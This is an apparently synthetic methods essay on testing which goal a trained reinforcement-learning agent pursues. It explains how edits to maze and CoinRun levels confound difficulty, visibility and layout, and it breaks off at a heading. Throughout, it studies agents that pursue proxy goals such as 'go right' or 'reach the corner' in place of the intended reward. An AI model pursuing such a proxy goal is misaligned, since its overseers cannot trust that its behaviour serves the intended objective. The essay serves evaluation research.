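# Holding Difficulty, Visibility and Layout Constant When Testing What an Agent Pursues

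## What a goal test measures and what an edit changes by accident

A goal test is an experiment to find out which outcome a trained AI system steers toward, as distinct from how skilled it is at getting there. Much of the work on such tests comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. The program being trained, called the agent, acts in an environment, often a game or a simulation. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward, which the designer sets up to be high when things go as intended. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over an episode (one run from start to finish).

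Environments of this kind usually come in many versions, called levels, each with its own walls, starting position and objects. A program generates thousands of levels so that the agent has to learn to navigate in general and cannot memorize one sequence of moves. A test-time edit is a change the tester makes to a level after training, such as moving the object that carries the reward. The tester leaves the network unchanged and observes whether the agent's behavior changes.

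### Why testers edit levels

The best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game that Langosco, Koch and colleagues adapted for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the episode. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent that had learned "get the coin" would therefore behave almost identically to one that had learned "go right", and watching them in those levels would not tell them apart. The reward was correct for the intended goal, "get the coin". "Go right" was a proxy goal, a different goal that produces much the same behavior in training.

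Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random accessible places. The trained agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

That edit ruled out a pure coin-seeker, but the agent might still have been trying to go right or to reach the tall wall at the end. To distinguish these goals, the testers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and continued through it every time, which fits "go right" but not "go to the wall".

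### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

Langosco and colleagues call this pattern goal misgeneralization. They define it as a case where an agent earns low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a reward other than the one used in training. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible in the new environment; in CoinRun, it dies or gets stuck. They also defined "acting capably" formally, by comparing how well the agent's path fits a goal-seeker with how well it fits a mechanical rule.

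Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, added the condition that the model must be capable of the intended goal in the test setting. Otherwise they count the bad result as a capability failure, even when the behavior looks purposeful. Under their provisional definition, a model is capable of a task in a setting if it can be tuned to do the task well there quickly relative to learning it from scratch, for example through brief further training on a little data. Goal misgeneralization then means that the model has the capabilities the intended goal needs in the test setting, but its behavior fits some other goal and not the intended one. This definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally.

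One of their examples shows both kinds of failure in the same agent. The agent must visit colored spheres in a certain order in a simulated 3D world, and it can learn the order by following an expert bot. When the testers swapped in a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected negative reward, while still steering competently around obstacles. When they flipped the agent's observations vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. Only the failure with the wrong-order bot was goal misgeneralization.

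The extra condition matters to anyone who edits levels. Suppose a tester moves the coin to a spot that needs a jump the agent never learned, and the agent runs past it to the right. The agent earns low reward, moves capably and seems to optimize "go right", so it could count as a case of goal misgeneralization under the wording of Langosco and colleagues, but not under that of Shah and colleagues. The CoinRun results do not fully establish whether the agents could have reached the moved coin. Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents in the training environments, where the coin typically sits at the end of the level. That count measures how well the agent crosses a level, but is weak evidence of how well it could reach a coin partway along. They did find that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results, so a network of this kind needs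 only a small amount of such experience to learn to go after the coin. But those agents had the mixed levels from the start of training, which differs somewhat from the quick tuning of a finished agent that Shah and colleagues have in mind.

Recent work builds the two-part idea into the scoring. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 different task sequences, in which each task was to reach an object of a given color and shape in an 8×8 maze. They then ran each agent in mazes that held two objects, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Because "neither" is a separate outcome, an agent that wanders without reaching either object is not counted as preferring one.

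### The cheese in the corner

A simpler maze makes it easier to see exactly what an edit does. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built an environment called Cheese in the Corner, modeled on one of the mazes from the 2022 experiments. A mouse moves up, down, left or right on a 13×13 grid. The generator independently places a wall in each cell with probability 25%. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode; otherwise, the episode ends after 128 steps. The agent receives the level as three grids of zeros and ones, marking the walls, the mouse and the cheese respectively. Each grid is 15×15 to make room for a border.

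The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner, where the cheese usually sits during training. The generator does not check that a path leads from the mouse to the cheese, so no agent can solve every level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define two kinds of levels, non-distinguishing and distinguishing. A policy is optimal for a goal in a level if no other policy earns a higher expected return there. The return is the total reward, with later reward counting slightly less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best expected return on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin.

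Levels with the cheese in the top-left corner are non-distinguishing because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so training on them never penalizes a mouse that seeks the corner. Levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing if the mouse can reach both places. A mouse that walks to the corner and sits there until time runs out then scores perfectly on the proxy goal and zero on the intended one. Agents trained in the standard way, on a fixed mixture of levels, kept showing goal misgeneralization in this maze until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing.

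The definition is slightly too broad for testing. If walls seal off the corner, every policy does equally badly on the proxy goal, so all of them count as optimal for it, including those that avoid the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, but an observer couldn't tell from a mouse's behavior there that it was seeking the corner. The definition only requires that the two goals can lead to different scores, while a tester needs levels where they lead to visibly different behavior.

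### What else changes when the cheese moves

A tester might take a training level, with the cheese in the corner, and move the cheese to another open cell. The tester means to change only the cheese's position. Position is a goal-relevant feature here, meaning a property of the level that at least one candidate goal refers to. But the move also changes several other things.

The distance changes, to begin with. In the training level the cheese and the corner are equally far from the mouse because they are the same cell; after the move the cheese may be two steps away or thirty. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found that distance goes with large differences in behavior. They studied a network from the 2022 maze experiments, one whose training cheese had always lain in the 5×5 region at the top right. They collected about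 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner part at a "decision square", and tried to predict which way the network would go. Three distances went into the prediction: from the corner to the cheese in a straight line, from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line, and from the decision square to the cheese in steps. The prediction was right 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the network pursues several goals depending on context. The practical upshot for a tester is awkward. A sample of mazes with the cheese mostly close by and a sample with the cheese mostly far off could well lead to opposite verdicts on the same network. (The figures are correlations across mazes, and a good part of the behavior remains unpredicted.)

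The available routes change too. The mouse has only one place to turn off for cheese at the end of a single corridor, while cheese on open ground may have dozens of equally short routes leading to it. For some cheese positions, the mouse must walk away from the cheese before approaching it. When a quarter of the cells are walls, moving the cheese one cell can take it from an easily reached spot into a sealed pocket.

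Visibility is how well an object can be detected in the input the agent receives, as opposed to the picture a person sees. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is a single 1 in its own grid, so the encoding is equally clear everywhere, though a network may not use it equally well in every position. Mini and colleagues, whose network works from images, found that straight-line distance to the cheese predicted the network's choice even after controlling for the number of steps. The network seemed more likely to go to cheese that was close on the screen, regardless of the length of the path.

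The moved cheese can also block the mouse's path. Collecting it ends the episode, so cheese in the only corridor to the corner makes the corner unreachable. A corner-seeking mouse that takes that corridor runs into the cheese, earns +1 and looks exactly like a cheese-seeker. Langosco and colleagues met this problem in another maze, where agents that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), a figure that excludes cases in which they had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

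Finally, moving the cheese makes the scene unfamiliar. If an agent trained only on levels with the cheese in the corner, the 1 in its cheese grid has always been in that corner. After the move, the agent sees cheese in a new place and a corner without cheese, both for the first time. Networks can behave strangely on unfamiliar inputs for reasons unrelated to goals, as the agent with the flipped observations did.

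### The comparison a tester wants and the one an edit gives

It helps to write this down. Let Y be the behavior that the tester records, for example the share of episodes in which the mouse reaches the cheese, and treat it as depending on four things:

Y(g, d, v, l)

Here g is the goal-relevant feature, in this case the position of the cheese, and v is visibility. Difficulty, d, is how hard a given goal is to reach in the level, measured without using the agent under test. Layout, l, is the walls, open cells and start position, without the objects under test. A subscript 0 marks the value in the original level and a subscript 1 the value after the edit. The tester wants to know what happens when only the feature changes:

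wanted effect = Y(g₁, d₀, v₀, l₀) − Y(g₀, d₀, v₀, l₀)

The naive procedure compares the agent's score on training levels with its score on freshly generated test levels. There all four differ:

naive effect = Y(g₁, d₁, v₁, l₁) − Y(g₀, d₀, v₀, l₀)

Adding and subtracting Y(g₁, d₀, v₀, l₀) shows how the two are related:

naive effect = wanted effect + [Y(g₁, d₁, v₁, l₁) − Y(g₁, d₀, v₀, l₀)]

An edit meant to test an agent's goal can also change its score through side effects. Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese in 95% of training levels and 60% of new test levels, but would reach it in 90% of levels where only the cheese had moved. The naive comparison shows a drop of 35 points. Only 5 of those points come from the position of the cheese, and the other 30 come from levels that are harder, have different walls or make the cheese less visible. Side effects can also raise the score. If the cheese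 often lies on the way to the corner, a mouse that seeks the corner will reach the cheese more often, which hides its goal.

Holding the layout fixed removes some of the accidental differences between levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each of their trained agents on 122 levels with identical walls and the same starting cell, one level for each possible position of the cheese. The resulting maps show "blind spots", positions where some agents score badly. But difficulty still varies with the cheese's position, and the best possible return shrinks as the shortest route grows. A low score at one position could mean that the agent neglects cheese there, or that the cheese there is hard or impossible to reach.

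Difficulty also needs a separate value for each candidate goal, because one overall number for a level would hide changes that affect the goals differently. In the maze there are at least two candidate goals, the cheese and the corner, and their difficulties are equal when the cheese sits in the corner. In a 13×13 grid without walls, a mouse in the center cell is 12 steps from the top-left corner. If the tester moves the cheese from there to the top-right corner, both difficulties stay at 12 and the mouse faces an even choice. If the tester puts the cheese two cells to the right of the mouse, the difficulty of the cheese falls to 2 while that of the corner stays at 12, and a mouse that collects the cheese may have done so only because it was so close. The other three corners are the only other cells 12 steps from the center, so even an empty grid leaves few fair places to put the cheese.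 Where there are walls, cheese in a corridor can raise the difficulty of the corner without moving it.

Statisticians describe the same problem with the potential-outcomes framework, in which every unit has one outcome for each treatment it might receive, and an effect is a difference between two of those outcomes. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2021), in *Conceptualizing experimental controls using the potential outcomes framework*, illustrate the choice of comparison with a hypothetical study of coffee and blood pressure. Comparing coffee with no drink gives the effect of everything in the cup. Comparing it with water removes the effect of the fluid, and comparing it with decaffeinated coffee isolates the effect of the caffeine. Comparing an edited level with the unedited training level is like comparing coffee with no drink, because it measures the effect of the whole edit, including every side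 effect. To isolate the effect of the cheese's position, a tester needs a comparison level that has the same side effects but keeps the cheese in its original position.

An AI agent is easier to study than a person in one respect. A person can receive only one treatment at a time, so the outcome under the other treatment is always missing, but a tester can run the same frozen network repeatedly on both the original level and the edited one. However, a suitable edited level may not exist. If the cheese was always in the corner during training, any level with the cheese elsewhere will be less familiar to the agent. That unfamiliarity comes with the new value of g, so changing the walls or distances cannot remove it.

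In such cases a tester can balance the side effect across both sides of the comparison, or measure it and report how behavior varies with it, as Mini and colleagues did with distance. Hunter and colleagues describe subjects who wait for their second blood-pressure reading in different rooms, one of them with live election results on television. If subjects are assigned to rooms at random, the stress evens out between the groups and the estimate stays unbiased but becomes noisier. If the room depends on which drink they were given, the estimate may be biased. An edit that always moves the cheese closer can cause the same bias, because the side effect arrives with the treatment every time. Hunter and colleagues also warn that a failed control is strong evidence of a flaw, provided the assumption behind it is sound, but a passed control cannot prove that the experiment was free of flaws.

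In Brown and Young's two-object mazes, both objects share the same walls and starting cell, and as long as the generator places them by the same rule, neither is closer on average over 100 episodes. Visibility is harder to balance. Their agents' choices followed shape more than color, with the cross as the strongest feature and black as the weakest. An agent that prefers crosses may have learned to value them, or its network may detect crosses more easily. Averaging over mazes cannot separate these explanations, because a cross looks the same in every maze.

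## Checking that the edited object is equally visible

An agent's choice between two objects is evidence about its goal only if it could detect both. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a yellow line in a maze, and the agents then took a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran the experiment with the original code, looked at the images the agents had received, and found that the agents often could not have detected both objects.

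### The line that vanished from half the levels

A human viewer sees the maze as a 512×512 image. The agent gets a copy shrunk to 64×64, in which each pixel represents a block of 64 pixels in the original. On a board of 25×25 squares, each square is two or three pixels wide in the agent's copy. In a random sample of 100 levels, the line had disappeared from this copy in about half and the gem in about 20%. Objects that remained visible covered one to four pixels.

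To see how much this matters, imagine an agent with no preference between the two objects. It goes to whichever one it can see, and picks at random if it sees both or neither. The gem is visible in 80% of levels and the line in 50%. If the two vanish independently, both are visible in 40% of levels, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. The indifferent agent then picks the gem in

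0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65

of levels. (This is arithmetic on the two published rates; neither paper reports it.) Independence turns out not to matter. Levels that show both objects, or neither, always split evenly, so the share is

1/2 + (v_gem − v_line)/2

where v is the fraction of levels in which an object is visible. A gap of 30 points in visibility becomes a lean of 15 points toward the gem. The formula also gives a tolerance: to keep the lean under 2 points, the two visibility rates have to be within 4 points of each other. A sample of 100 levels cannot establish that, because a rate near 50% then has a standard error of 5 points.

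The 2022 result still holds, but its interpretation changes. With 102 trials, 89% is too far above 65% to be luck. An agent that takes the gem whenever it can see it, and otherwise reaches either object with equal chance, would score 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, almost exactly the observed figure. The 89% should therefore be compared with a floor of 65% and a ceiling of about 90%, rather than the 50% and 100% a reader would naturally assume. These numbers are rough, since the visibility rates and the 89% come from different samples of levels.

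Even when both objects were visible, a line and a gem that each cover one or two pixels have hardly any shape to tell them apart, so the test of color against shape favored color. The yellow of the gem was also a slightly different shade from the yellow of the line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it. The line presumably vanished about as often during training, when it was the only source of reward, as in the tests. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have learned a search routine for levels where they couldn't see the line, such as following the left wall. An agent doing this would take whichever object came first along its route.

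### Rebuilding the maze and retraining the agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a version of the maze without these differences. They redrew the line and the gem in the eight colors whose red, green and blue values are each 0 or 255. They fixed the maze at 5×5 squares with no padding, which makes each square nearly 13 pixels wide in the agent's input. They removed dead ends, so that an agent never has to cross one object to reach the other, and let either object end the episode in the test levels. Training one agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, down from 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and run over 10 million test episodes.

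They recorded the share of test runs in which each agent reached a given object before the other, and the mean length of an episode as a proxy for skill. A trained agent takes 4 steps on average to reach a goal object, and an agent that moves at random takes 96. They also made one of the objects invisible to see how often an agent steps on something it is not looking for. An agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to a yellow line, so they counted 80% as full preference. Other tests need this correction for chance as well.

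The first agent they trained preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in 2022, so the original preference did not depend on the red line being missing. They then trained 100 agents the same way, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem, but several equally skilled agents had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some lost much of their skill.

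Their explanation starts from the way a network receives color. An image arrives as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and zero in blue. A network that learns to find a yellow line can use any channel in which the line stands out, and nothing in the training favors one of them over another. On a black background only red and green are of use, and the color values determine what each kind of network can pick up:

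| Objects in the test maze | Network that relies on the red channel | Network that relies on the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line, yellow gem | both | gem only |
| Green line, yellow gem | gem only | both |
| Red line, green line | red line only | green line only |

If this is right, an agent that relies on green takes the yellow gem over the red line because it cannot detect the red line, not because it prefers yellow. Under Ramanauskas and Şimşek's hypothesis, the same agent would prefer the line if it were green. The agent would seem to care about color in one test and shape in the other, even though its network and goal were the same in both.

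Several results support the hypothesis. The original-style mazes had textured backgrounds that leaned toward certain colors, which could make one color channel more useful than another. When the experimenters switched to black backgrounds and trained 100 new agents, the red-line and green-line tests gave much more similar results. In a direct choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and a regression of one preference on the other explained a little over half of the variation (R² = 0.56).

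Ramanauskas and Şimşek admit that this leaves a good deal unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned the shape and also liked green. Agents trained on a red line against black could use only the red channel, and the experimenters expected them to generalize uniformly. Faced with a yellow line and a red gem, these agents split roughly evenly, and the experimenters say they do not know why. The evidence is also correlational, because it compares agents with one another. Blanking one channel in a trained agent's input would test the hypothesis more directly, but the resulting image would be unfamiliar to the agent.

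The results can also depend on the training seed. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A yellow line on black does not appear in the blue channel, so this agent may have relied on blue. A test of a single agent could happen to pick such an outlier, so a claim about what a training procedure produces needs several seeds.

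### Rendering the input and counting pixels

The easiest check is to save the final array that goes into the network, after all shrinking, cropping and recoloring, and look at it. The tester should enlarge it without smoothing and view each channel separately. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did this, and the missing red line is obvious in their side-by-side images.

The standard preprocessing of Atari games can hide an edit from the agent at many steps. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the 2013 version, in which software turns a 210×160 color frame gray, shrinks it to 110×84, crops it to 84×84 and passes on only one frame in every three or four. Converting to gray can erase a change of color. With the usual brightness weights of 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue, pure red comes out at 76 on a scale of 255, and so does a green of intensity 130. Recoloring an object from one to the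 other would be obvious on the screen but would not change the agent's input. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) reports that in most games the preprocessing also removes the on-screen score, which people watching the game still see.

A single saved frame can also mislead, so the tester has to save the whole sequence of inputs. In Space Invaders, as *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) explains, the enemy's shots appear only on every second frame, and an agent that receives only the frames in between never sees them. Even with the whole sequence, a person can inspect dozens of levels by eye but not thousands, and recognizes a smudge as a gem because they already know where it is.

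The tester then renders each level twice through the full pipeline, with and without the object, and counts the pixels that differ. The count shows how often the object disappears and how large it is when visible. Counting takes little enough compute to run on every test level rather than a sample of 100. *Relational Neural Expectation Maximization* (2018) also adjusted an experiment for objects this small, reducing the noise added to Space Invaders images because the bullets occupied only one or two pixels.

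However, the count gives a pixel that changes from 100 to 101 the same weight as one that changes from 0 to 255. It also ignores arrangement, so a four-pixel line and a four-pixel gem get the same score whether or not anyone could tell them apart.

Testing only on levels where both objects meet some minimum visibility can skew the sample, because the objects in those levels may lie in particular parts of the board. Redesigning the environment avoids that problem, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek concede that their simplified mazes may be too uniform for agents to learn anything that generalizes meaningfully.

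### Contrast in each channel

To find out how strongly an object stands out, the tester uses the same two renderings and takes, for each channel, the average absolute difference over the object's pixels:

contrast in channel c = average of |value with object − value without object|

On a black background, a yellow line has contrasts of 255 in red, 255 in green and 0 in blue, and a red line has 255, 0 and 0. On a mid-gray background of 128, the contrasts are nearly equal, at 127, 127 and 128 for the yellow line and 127, 128 and 128 for the red line. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried gray, the difference between the red-line and green-line tests disappeared, as they had expected, but the agents lost much more of their skill in the tests.

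With textured backgrounds, a single average over all levels hides too much, because an object can stand out on one texture and blend into another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed the bias toward certain colors by plotting each texture's intensity in each color channel.

Contrast numbers can miss differences in how visible an object is to an agent. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, but a network that learned to detect a bright mark may not respond to a dark one. On a gray background, the yellow line is brighter than its surroundings in the green channel and the red line is darker. The calculation also ignores the rest of the image. On black backgrounds, agents that preferred the red line to the green one lost some skill and agents with the opposite preference did not, although the two lines have equal contrast in their own channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the colors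 of the walls or the mouse caused this. Some agents trained on a red line chose it over a blue or green line more than 80% of the time. This is more often than a full preference for red would produce, which suggests that they steered around the other line, perhaps because they took it for a wall.

### The step at which the object comes into view

Many environments show the agent only part of the level at a time. In a scrolling game such as CoinRun, a coin may appear ten steps into the episode or never. The tester replays each episode, counts the object's pixels at every step, and records the first step where the count is above zero. If one object tends to appear at step 3 and another at step 30, the agent has often committed to a route before the second object appears.

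In a maze where the agent gets a still picture of the whole board, it can see the object either from the first step or never. The maze studies discussed so far mostly use such boards, so differences in when the object comes into view don't affect their comparisons.

The measure's weakness is that it depends partly on the agent's own behavior. An agent that always runs right will see objects on the right sooner, so a tester who keeps only the episodes in which both objects came into view is selecting on the behavior under test. It helps to compute the step along a fixed route as well, such as the shortest path from the start to each object, which depends only on the level. Neither version shows whether the agent noticed the object when it appeared or remembered it after it scrolled away.

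### Training a detector

The last check is whether the object can be found in the input. The tester trains a small image classifier on the same shrunken images to report whether the object is present, or which square it is in, and measures its accuracy on new levels for each variant. If the classifier locates the gem in 99% of levels and the line in 70%, the two are not equally visible, even if their pixel counts match. The accuracy reflects the combined effect of size, contrast, clutter and camouflage.

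A detector trained on every variant has an advantage over the agent, which may never have seen a red line before the test. A stricter check is to train the detector only on the object from the agent's training levels and then test it on the edited one. The agents in the color-versus-shape study came to rely on different channels depending on the seed, so this check needs several detectors with different seeds to show whether the edited object is reliably detectable or only detectable by some networks.

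A separate detector cannot show that the agent's own network registers the object. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations, can come closer. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, as it navigated mazes written as text. The probes recovered a coarse map from the activations, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The activations held broader spatial information before the model reasoned about its move and were more focused on the next action afterward, so a probe applied only after the reasoning could miss an object that the model had registered earlier.

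Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents have two outputs, the policy and an estimate of future reward called the critic. On 950 images from various stages of the game, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate. The experimenters also calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents skipped the coin somewhat less often than this predicts, even when they had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. So the coin seems to have had some influence on the policy, though a tester who looked only at the critic would have concluded that it had none.

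### When both objects are perfectly visible

Two objects can pass all these checks and still differ in how easily a network learns to use them. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish availability, how easily a network can extract a feature from its input, from predictivity, how reliably the feature indicates the right answer. In one experiment they trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square, each with a color that hinted at the correct label. When both hints were equally reliable, the network relied more on the larger shape, and this reliance grew with the difference in size. At an availability ratio of 4 to 1 favoring the circle, the network over-relied on the circle even when its color was the less reliable hint.

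They also varied availability directly, using artificial data in which they could amplify one feature relative to another. Repeating a feature in the input is one way to amplify it. Purely linear networks were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce a bias, and deeper networks were more biased. A later paper, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), proposes measures of availability for realistic datasets, which would let a tester estimate how easily a network learns to use an object before training an agent on it.

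Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested repetition in a maze environment called Cheese on a Dish. The intended goal is again the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach a dish. In non-distinguishing levels the cheese sits on the dish. In distinguishing levels they are apart, and collecting either one ends the episode. As in Cheese in the Corner, neither object can fade or disappear, but the input encodes the cheese once and the dish several times. It consists of the three grids from Cheese in the Corner and D identical copies of a grid that marks the dish, with D set to 6 in the main experiments.

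They added the copies because the two goals are otherwise symmetric. The copies bias the network slightly toward the dish, which makes the goal misgeneralization clearer. In an appendix they varied D and trained each agent for 200 million steps. With a single copy, every training method was somewhat robust to goal misgeneralization, even when distinguishing levels were rare. With more copies, agents trained on a fixed mixture of levels became significantly more likely to go for the dish, while methods that keep selecting training levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible score remained about as robust.

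A detector would find the cheese and the dish equally easily, at close to 100% each, yet the number of copies of each object's grid in the input changed which one the agents learned to pursue. Whether this is a visibility problem depends on when the difference arises. If the dish has six copies throughout training and testing, the agent may well have learned to pursue the dish because of the copies, and the test result is correct. If the number of copies changes only at test time, the change is an accidental side effect that the tester should remove. A tester who adds a new object to an environment with grid inputs should therefore check how many grids show it, as well as whether it can be detected.

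### Text grids and partial views

Language-model agents often receive a maze as text, with one character for each cell. Pixels and contrast don't apply to text, but tokenization can cause a similar problem. Before the network processes text, the model's software splits it into chunks called tokens, and common strings become single tokens. A row of wall symbols such as "####" may be one token, and replacing its third character with a goal symbol may split it into three. An object next to a wall can therefore look quite different to the model from one in open space, although each is one character.

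Arghal and colleagues wrote their grids so that each cell is exactly one token. In other text environments, a tester can run the tokenizer on both versions of a level and confirm that the object has its own token in each and that the total count is the same. This check does not cover distance within the text. In a grid 15 cells wide, the cell to the right of the agent is one token away and the cell below is at least 15 tokens away, so moving an object down a column shifts it much further through the text than moving it along a row. That mattered little for the model Arghal and colleagues tested, whose performance did not change significantly when they rotated the grids or swapped rows and columns, but another model could be more sensitive. A tester can also ask the model where the object is, although a model that answers correctly may still not use the information when it chooses its moves.

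Checking that the edited object is equally visible is harder under partial observability, where the agent sees only part of the level at each step. Arghal and colleagues showed the agent the whole grid, partly so that memory and exploration would not confound the results. They had also observed that language-model agents, including frontier models, do poorly in grids they can only partly see and often retrace their steps needlessly. In such grids, an agent may fail to reach an object because it explores poorly, not because of its goal.

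The agent should also be compared with the best policy that receives the same observations. Suppose the cheese is far to the left in one level and far to the right in another, the two levels look identical from the start, and there is time to search only one side. A policy built for either level scores 1 on that level, but no single policy can average more than 0.5 across both. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this unavoidable shortfall the irreducible regret, which is 0.5 in this example. An agent that misses the cheese in half of such levels may therefore be pursuing it as well as possible. A tester who compares it with a planner that knows the whole map would wrongly conclude that it is not pursuing the cheese.

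## Computing difficulty from the level: path length, layout and planners

Two objects can be equally visible and still differ in how hard they are to reach. An agent's success rate doesn't isolate this difficulty, because it depends on the agent's goal as well as its skill. Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese in 90% of episodes in one maze and 40% in another. The second maze may be harder, or it may be just as easy and the mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese more often. A tester who takes the 40% as a sign of difficulty, and compares the second maze only with others where the mouse scores 40%, removes the effect that the test should detect.

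Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran into a related problem during training, because their methods choose levels by the agent's shortfall and so need to know the best possible score. One version estimated that score as the highest return the agent had earned in the level, and another computed it by solving the level with an algorithm. The choice mattered most in Keys and Chests, a maze where the mouse collects keys and uses them up to open chests. Its distinguishing levels have few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high return there by chance, and its best return was a misleading estimate. Their most flexible method did worse with that estimate than ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, but with the computed score it was robust at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried.

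A measure that depends on the agent can also look like a property of the level. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained one network to build mazes for another to solve. They tracked the number of wall blocks, the distance from start to goal and the length of the shortest path, all of which depend only on the maze. To show how complex the agent's behavior had become, they also tracked "solved path length", the shortest path length of mazes the agent had completed. In a goal test, though, an agent that ignores the cheese would have a short solved path length however easy the mazes were.

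### Counting the steps

The basic measure is optimal path length, the number of steps on the shortest route from the start to an object or place. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a working group's recommendations on robot navigation, advises against straight-line distance because a wall can separate an agent from a nearby goal.

Breadth-first search finds the shortest route on a grid. The program writes 0 in the mouse's cell, 1 in every open cell next to it, 2 in every unnumbered open cell next to a 1, and so on until no cell gets a new number. The number in the cheese's cell is the optimal path length, d. The same run gives the distance to the corner and every other reachable cell. Open cells left without a number are unreachable.

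A* searches for a path to one target. For each cell it has reached, it adds the steps taken so far, g, to an estimate of the steps remaining, h, and it always continues from the cell with the smallest g + h. On a grid without diagonal moves, the usual estimate is the Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus the number of columns between the cell and the target. Walls can only lengthen a route, so this estimate never exceeds the true distance, which guarantees that A* returns a shortest path. Arghal and colleagues used A* with this estimate to find the optimal moves against which they scored their language model.

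The Floyd–Warshall algorithm fills in a table D of the distances between all pairs of cells. Each cell starts at distance 0 from itself, 1 from its open neighbors and infinity from everything else. The algorithm then takes each cell k in turn and checks whether a route through k is shorter than the best one so far:

D(i, j) ← min( D(i, j), D(i, k) + D(k, j) )

On a 13×13 grid, this takes 169³ (about 4.8 million) checks, which is little work for a computer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this method. The table is convenient for trying many combinations of start and cheese position in one layout.

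The search has to follow the rules of the environment as well as its walls. In Cheese on a Dish, touching the dish ends the episode, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues count a separate dish as an obstruction on the way to the cheese. A search for the route to the corner must likewise treat the cheese as a wall. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the shortest path is not always the fastest, because the fastest path depends on how the agent moves and which way it faces at the start. If a grid-world agent has to use an action each time it turns, the tester can search over pairs of cell and heading and count actions instead of cells.

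### From steps to the best possible score

Path length sets a ceiling on the agent's return. In Cheese in the Corner, the reward of 1 arrives on step d at the earliest, and each step of delay multiplies it by the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. The first step carries no discount, so the best possible return is

best return = γ^(d−1)

With γ = 0.99, the best return is 0.99¹¹ = 0.895 when the cheese is 12 steps away and 0.99²³ = 0.794 when it is 24 steps away. If the tester moves the cheese from the nearer position to the farther one, the return of a mouse that always takes the shortest route to the cheese falls by 0.10, although its goal has not changed.

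The size of the loss depends on γ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained with γ = 0.999, at which the same move lowers the best return only from 0.989 to 0.977, and even a 128-step route would reduce the return by just 12%. The deep blind spots in their maps of cheese positions must therefore come from cheese that the agents missed or could not reach, not from discounting.

To remove the effect of discounting, the tester can divide the agent's return by the best possible one. If the agent reaches the cheese after p steps and the shortest path takes d steps, the result is γ^(p−1) / γ^(d−1) = γ^(p−d), which depends only on the number of extra steps.

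This division fails if the cheese is unreachable. Then d is infinite and the best return is 0, so the level can't be used to test whether the agent pursues the cheese. Dennis and colleagues give such mazes a shortest path length of 0, as does *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), which tracks the same path length and block counts. This convention makes an unsolvable maze look like the easiest one possible. If 20% of the mazes in a batch are unsolvable and the others average 20 steps, the batch average is 16. A tester should report the share of unsolvable mazes separately and calculate the average path length from the rest.

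### The step limit

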